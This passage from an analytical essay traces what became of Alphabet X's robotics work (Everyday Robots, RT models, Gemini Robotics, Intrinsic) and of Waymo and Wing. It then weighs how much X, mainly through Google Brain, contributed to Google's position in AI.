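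This advice conflicted with Google's research. SayCan and RT-1 needed varied tasks in a kitchen, while a cleaning product had to do one task thousands of times without a mistake. RT-1's 97% success rate was an excellent research result, but a robot with that rate would fail about three times in every 100 tasks.

### Where the robots and researchers went

In February 2023, a spokeswoman for Everyday Robots said that some of the technology and part of the team would join existing robotics work in Google Research (Wessling, 2023, *Alphabet closes Everyday Robots among layoffs*). But X says the technology went into DeepMind's robotics efforts in January 2023. Most likely, X's account leaves out that Google Research took over the technology and staff first, and that its robotics work became part of Google DeepMind after the merger that April. This fits Brøndmo's statement that the robots and a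 small number of people "eventually landed at Google DeepMind".

Carolina Parada helped lead SayCan and RT-1 as a member of Robotics at Google, and by 2025 she was head of robotics at Google DeepMind, according to *How we built the new family of Gemini Robotics models* (Meares, 2025).

Google's researchers kept using the machines after the closure. RT-2 followed in July 2023 and ran on the same Everyday Robots model as RT-1, according to the survey *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2023). RT-1 had learned mainly from robot demonstrations. For RT-2, the researchers took a model trained on images and text from the web and trained it further to produce robot actions. The review *Transfer Learning in Robotics* (2023) reports that RT-2 could apply ideas from the web, such as how objects relate to each other in space, to tasks missing from the robot data. A later project pooled 60 datasets from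 22 types of robot, extending the earlier RT-1 work with the Kuka arms.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics, a version of Gemini 2.0 adapted to control robots. In one demonstration, a robot dunked a miniature basketball in a toy hoop without training for that task, according to Axios' *Google looks to give AI its arms and legs* (2025). The model's successor, Gemini Robotics 2, can control a humanoid's whole body and adapt to a new machine in a few hours. DeepMind's own figures show that it is still slow and clumsy at the most delicate tasks, according to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*.

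These models depend much less on X's hardware. Parada's team tested the 2025 version on ALOHA, a two-armed robot common in research labs. Boston Dynamics, which Alphabet sold, has used a Gemini Robotics model to help its four-legged robot Spot tidy a living room.

### Intrinsic

X's other large robotics project was Intrinsic, which makes software for programming industrial robots, so that a manufacturer can build an application from ready-made skills instead of writing thousands of lines of code. It spent five and a half years at X before becoming a separate Alphabet company in July 2021, according to The American Bazaar, so it would have started at about the time X took in Rubin's robot teams. Intrinsic survived the cuts of January 2023 but lost 40 people, about 17% of its staff, as 9to5Google (2023) reported.

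Intrinsic joined Google on February 25, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google brings robotics software company Intrinsic in-house to accelerate physical AI* (2026). It is separate from Google DeepMind, though some coverage was unclear on this point. Intrinsic describes itself as "a distinct group within Google" that works closely with DeepMind and uses Gemini models and Google's cloud. Google thus keeps research on general robot models in one unit and the software that factories use in another, whereas Everyday Robots had tried to do both jobs in a single project.

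### Waymo and Wing

Waymo, the former self-driving car project, left X in December 2016 as a separate Alphabet company and has stayed outside Google's AI units. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. The engineering lead's essay on robots explains why such a business takes so long to build. A robot that does a third of a cleaning team's work already saves time, but a car that needs a driver ready to take over at any second is worth little more than an ordinary one. Alphabet funded Waymo through that wait but did not do the same for Everyday Robots.

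Waymo has nevertheless drawn on Google's AI research for years. In 2018 it said that work with Brain had cut its errors in detecting pedestrians a hundredfold within months. Waymo and DeepMind also tried a method that trains many networks at once under different settings, such as learning rates, and regularly replaces the weaker networks with altered copies of the stronger ones. In 2019 the two companies reported that a network trained this way to detect pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists produced 24% fewer false alarms than a version engineers had tuned by hand.

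The newer exchanges involve Google DeepMind's largest models. In 2024 Waymo's researchers described EMMA, an experimental system built on Gemini that plans a car's path directly from camera images. It was not a replacement for the software on the road because it could handle only a few images at a time and did not use lidar, the laser sensors on Waymo's cars. In February 2026 Waymo introduced a simulator based on Genie 3, a DeepMind model that generates interactive virtual worlds. Waymo uses it to create camera and lidar data for events its cars rarely or never encounter, such as a tornado.

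Wing, the drone delivery company, also remains a separate Alphabet business. It carries small orders to customers' homes, including groceries from Walmart stores.

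## How important X was to Google's lead in AI

In February 2015 the New York Times asked Astro Teller what responsibility X had to Google's bottom line, and whether any of its products had delivered yet. Teller replied that Google Brain alone was producing value for Google "comparable to the total costs of Google X". Barrie quoted the answer in *CRITICS BE DAMNED*, and Uberbin's *Astro Teller y el ROI de Google X* reprinted it with the questions.

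In *The Moonshot Mindset with Adam Savage and Sergey Brin* (June 2026), Brin called Brain the most important project to come from X and noted that neural networks were unpopular when it began. X makes the largest claim, saying on its press page that Brain "enabled today's revolutionary advances in AI and machine learning".

Teller, Brin and X all have a stake in X's reputation, but Brin's judgment is still easy to accept because it only ranks Brain against X's other projects. A reporter with no stake in X reached much the same view ten years earlier in The New York Times' *They Promised Us Jet Packs. They Promised the Bosses Profit* (2016), which called Brain "arguably the biggest success".

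People who praise or criticize X often conflate questions that have different answers. Brain could have been worth more to Google than X cost, even if Google would have built a similar team without X. X could also have been essential to creating Brain without having a method that can repeat that success.

### Whether X paid for itself

"Comparable" means roughly equal, but retellings have made the claim stronger. In *The Great A.I. Awakening*, a New York Times Magazine article, Lewis-Kraus (2016) recalled the head of X saying that Brain "had paid for the entirety of X's costs". In *Google*, an episode of their business podcast Acquired, Gilbert and Rosenthal (2025) said that Teller had told the Times that Brain's gains had "way more than funded" the other bets at X and throughout the company.

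Teller gave no figures in 2015 and did not make clear whether he meant one year's costs or everything X had spent since 2010. X kept its budget secret, but Barrie cites a Boston Globe report that Google had spent billions on the laboratory. As a rough ceiling, The New York Times pointed to Alphabet's loss of about $800 million on everything outside Google in the first quarter of 2016. At that rate, the loss would be about $3.2 billion a year, and X accounted for only part of it.

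Brain could have produced gains on that scale. Gilbert and Rosenthal point out that a small improvement to an enormous business is worth a lot of money. If Google earned $50 billion a year from advertising, a 2% increase would add $1 billion. But Teller compared Brain's value to Google with X's costs, and left out what Google spent to get that value. After 2012, Google paid for Brain's researchers and computers, and its product teams had to fit neural networks into their services. Some of the improvement would also have come from other methods. X's share of the gain must therefore be smaller than Teller's comparison suggests.

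Teller made another argument in late 2016, when Guizzo asked him, in *Astro Teller, Captain of Moonshots at X, on the Future of AI*, about reports that X was under pressure to deliver a windfall. Teller told readers to imagine selling everything that had graduated from X, and promised that it would sell for many times what it had cost to build. He again gave no figures. This argument is stronger than the one about Brain because it includes the self-driving cars that were about to become Waymo. But it is about X as an investment, and a high price for Waymo wouldn't show that X had made Google good at AI.

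The New York Times proposed a harder test, under which X succeeds only if one of its companies comes to rival search advertising in revenue. Brain can't pass that test, however much money it made, because it never became a company and much of its value came through Google's existing business.

X may also have helped Google by bringing it publicity. The Atlantic put X on its cover in 2017 with Derek Thompson's article *Google X and the Science of Radical Creativity*, about reviving "the lost art of invention". Thompson wrote that X signals to people inside and outside the company that Page and Brin are still nurturing their early idealism in what has become an advertising business.

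Critics describe the same effect less kindly. Silicon Valley Watcher's *$GOOG's X And The Science Of Media Distraction* (2017) called Thompson's article well written but implied in its own headline that X is a media distraction. Rafał Pikuła, who met Teller at Google's Warsaw office for Spider's Web's *Wizjoner czy ściemniacz na usługach Big Techu* (2026), suggested half-jokingly that X's less official job is public relations. Competitors and venture capitalists gave The New York Times a harsher theory, that X exists to distract regulators from Google's search business.

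Nobody has put a value on this publicity, and there is little sign that it helped Google keep its AI researchers. Elon Musk and Sam Altman tried to recruit some of them at a dinner in 2015, before founding OpenAI. According to Gilbert and Rosenthal, almost all of them said nothing would make them leave, citing Google's high pay, excellent colleagues and superior computers, but not X's image.

### What Google would have done without X

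When Brain left X, it had fewer than ten people and, as Lewis-Kraus put it, "only a vague sense for what might ultimately come of it all". By late 2016 it had about a hundred people. Lewis-Kraus attributes the early results to resources more than new ideas. Researchers had proposed many of the methods in the 1980s and 1990s, and Google finally supplied enough computers and people to make them work. Dean and Corrado came from Google, as did the computers.

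Much of the work that made Brain valuable came later. In February 2016, Dean and Corrado proposed to the director of Google Translate that a neural network replace ten years of code. He thought it might take three years. The teams did it in nine months, and the new system improved translations by about as much as the old one had in its lifetime. Dean had also calculated that if everyone spoke to their Android phone for three minutes a day, Google would need two or three times as many computers. Google designed its own AI chips, called TPUs, to avoid that. The Transformer followed in 2017. Google had bought DeepMind separately, for $550 million according to Gilbert and Rosenthal.

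Google had also been working on language models for a decade before Brain. Around 2001 two of its engineers, George Harik and Noam Shazeer, began building models that estimated which words were likely to follow others. Gilbert and Rosenthal say this work led to the spelling corrections in Google's search engine, and that Dean used one of the models in 2003 to match advertisements to web pages. A few years later Dean helped the translation team cut the time a much larger model took to translate a sentence from 12 hours to a tenth of a second. None of these models used deep learning, but Google had learned from building them how to run large statistical models across its data centers.

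Even Google's practice of hiring professors part-time began before X. Sebastian Thrun came to Google from Stanford in 2007 and persuaded Page and Brin to bring in other academics who wanted to keep their university posts. That December, Thrun invited Geoffrey Hinton to give a talk on neural networks. Hiring academics part-time worked so well that it encouraged the founders to set up X, and Andrew Ng later joined on the same terms.

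Despite all this, Google had no successful deep learning team by 2010. It had tried large neural networks twice, in projects called Brains on Borg and Cortex, and neither had really worked. Most people at the company expected the next attempt to fail too.

Google would almost certainly have tried again by 2013, because by then there was strong evidence that deep learning worked. Ng's students at Stanford were getting good results on speech before Brain had published anything. In 2012 Hinton and his students won the ImageNet image recognition contest with a network trained on two gaming graphics cards. Its error rate was about 15%, compared with about 25% for the previous best. Baidu, the Chinese search company, offered $12 million for their company, DNNresearch. Hinton then held an auction from a hotel room in Lake Tahoe, in which Google, Microsoft and DeepMind also bid. Gilbert and Rosenthal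 take this account from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. Facebook, which had no equivalent of X, started its own AI laboratory in 2013. Without X, Google would have seen the same results and had the same rivals, so X probably brought Google's deep learning team forward by one or two years.

Those years came at a good time, since Hinton had already worked with Brain as an intern when the auction began. He and his students stopped the bidding at $44 million because they wanted to go to Google, and knowing the team must have influenced that choice.

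Brain may also have made it easier for Google to buy DeepMind. Gilbert and Rosenthal argue that because Brain was already putting neural networks into Google's products, Page could let DeepMind stay in London and concentrate on research. Facebook reportedly offered up to $800 million but wouldn't let Demis Hassabis keep control. Brain's possible role in the deal is the best argument that X had a lasting, though indirect, effect on Google's AI. Page's own enthusiasm probably mattered more. He had told his executives "Let's really go big" on deep learning, and Hassabis felt that Page understood what DeepMind was for.

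X's defenders can reply that an early start is worth most when an idea is out of fashion, which was Brin's point about neural networks. Hinton had spent decades among computer scientists who regarded neural networks as a disproven folly. When Quoc Le took them up in 2006, a former adviser wrote to ask why. According to Lewis-Kraus, X was already paying for Ng's experiments, then called Project Marvin, when Dean heard about them in early 2011. Dean has since dated his own start several months later. He joined in his "20 percent" time, which Google employees could spend on projects outside their main job.

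X probably made the most difference in those first months. Google tolerated unfashionable work if a respected engineer supported it. When colleagues told Harik that language models were a waste of his and Shazeer's talents, he answered that Sanjay Ghemawat liked the idea and that nobody in the world was as smart as Ghemawat. Dean's support could protect Brain in the same way. But Ng was a part-time consultant without that standing, and he was proposing something that had already failed twice at Google. X gave him money before Dean was involved.

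This falls well short of enabling today's advances in AI. Hinton's group in Toronto won the ImageNet contest without X, and its result persuaded far more of the field than Brain's cat experiment did. Gilbert and Rosenthal suggest that the cat experiment led to hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue for Google, Facebook and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. But they also give the Toronto network much of the credit for starting the new era, and it is hard to see how one experiment could have earned so much for three companies. Brain's later work supports X's claim better, but all of it happened after Brain had left X. That work includes the Transformer and the training of researchers such as Dario Amodei, who left Brain for OpenAI and later founded Anthropic. X comes much closer to the truth on its page about Brain, where it says more modestly that the team was central in taking deep learning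 from universities into commercial products.

### Whether X can do it again

Brain began before X had much of a process for developing projects. Teller, who compares X to "a modern day Bell Labs", still names Brain first among the world-changing projects that X's systematic process aims to produce. Thrun, who led X until 2012, told Bloomberg that he gave projects as much money as they wanted and wasn't really aware of his budget. Teller took over the year Brain left, and then set up the team that stress-tests ideas. X later added bonuses for people who end their own projects, and a stage called Foundry, where teams turn a technology into a product with a business plan.

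The looser early X also produced Google Glass, the computer glasses that former employees told The New York Times were the worst case of promoting a project before it was ready. X's managers had good reasons to tighten the rules. But because Brain came from the earlier X, its success is evidence for giving capable people money and leaving them alone, and only weak evidence for the system Teller describes now.

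By 2016 X was also discouraging its staff from working on Google's main business, because Google had its own machine learning research group. A team like Brain would therefore have had trouble starting at X only four years after Brain left. Thompson described X's purpose as creating companies that could become the next Google rather than solving Google's problems, which was Brain's main achievement.

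G. Pascal Zachary, a professor at Arizona State University, told The New York Times that central research laboratories had generally not produced much for the corporations that funded them. Xerox, for example, pioneered the graphical interface for computers, but Apple turned it into a giant business. Brain did better, and its work reached Google's products within a year or so. Yet Google later had a similar experience with language models. According to Bloomberg, Google had invented much of the technology behind ChatGPT and then feared that OpenAI was overtaking it. Google then turned away from long shots, so X declined within the company partly because of the technology it is proudest of helping.

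X had already begun to change by then. 9to5Google's *Alphabet layoffs impact robot and health efforts* (2023) summarized a Business Insider report that X, with about 500 employees, was scaling back its most ambitious projects to bring in revenue faster. Staff had noticed X killing projects earlier than usual, and hardware was giving way to AI. Teller had also set financial targets, according to EMARKETER's *Google X moonshots like teleportation take a backseat to climate adaptation*, including a return of more than 26% for Alphabet and 20 new companies by 2030, with at least four each worth over 5% of Alphabet's market value. Another project like Brain would not count as one of the 20, because it would move to Google instead of becoming a company.

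Some former employees told Bloomberg in 2024 that X had become a glorified startup incubator. One of them, Kathryn Zealand, worked at X on an exoskeleton to help people like her grandmother move around. X's leaders encouraged her to consider warehouse workers or video game controllers instead, and she left to build the original version at her own startup, Skip. A smaller budget wouldn't necessarily rule out another Brain, which needed few people and borrowed Google's computers. Pressure to find paying customers early would be a bigger obstacle, because Brain had no paying customers.

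Facebook and Amazon tried to copy X by setting up similar laboratories, and Google created another of its own, called Area 120. The idea clearly appealed to rich companies, but that doesn't show it worked for them. By 2024, Bloomberg was reporting that large technology companies had narrowed their ambitions. Apple had abandoned its car, Meta had cut back some of its hardware projects, and Amazon and Microsoft were putting their money into AI.
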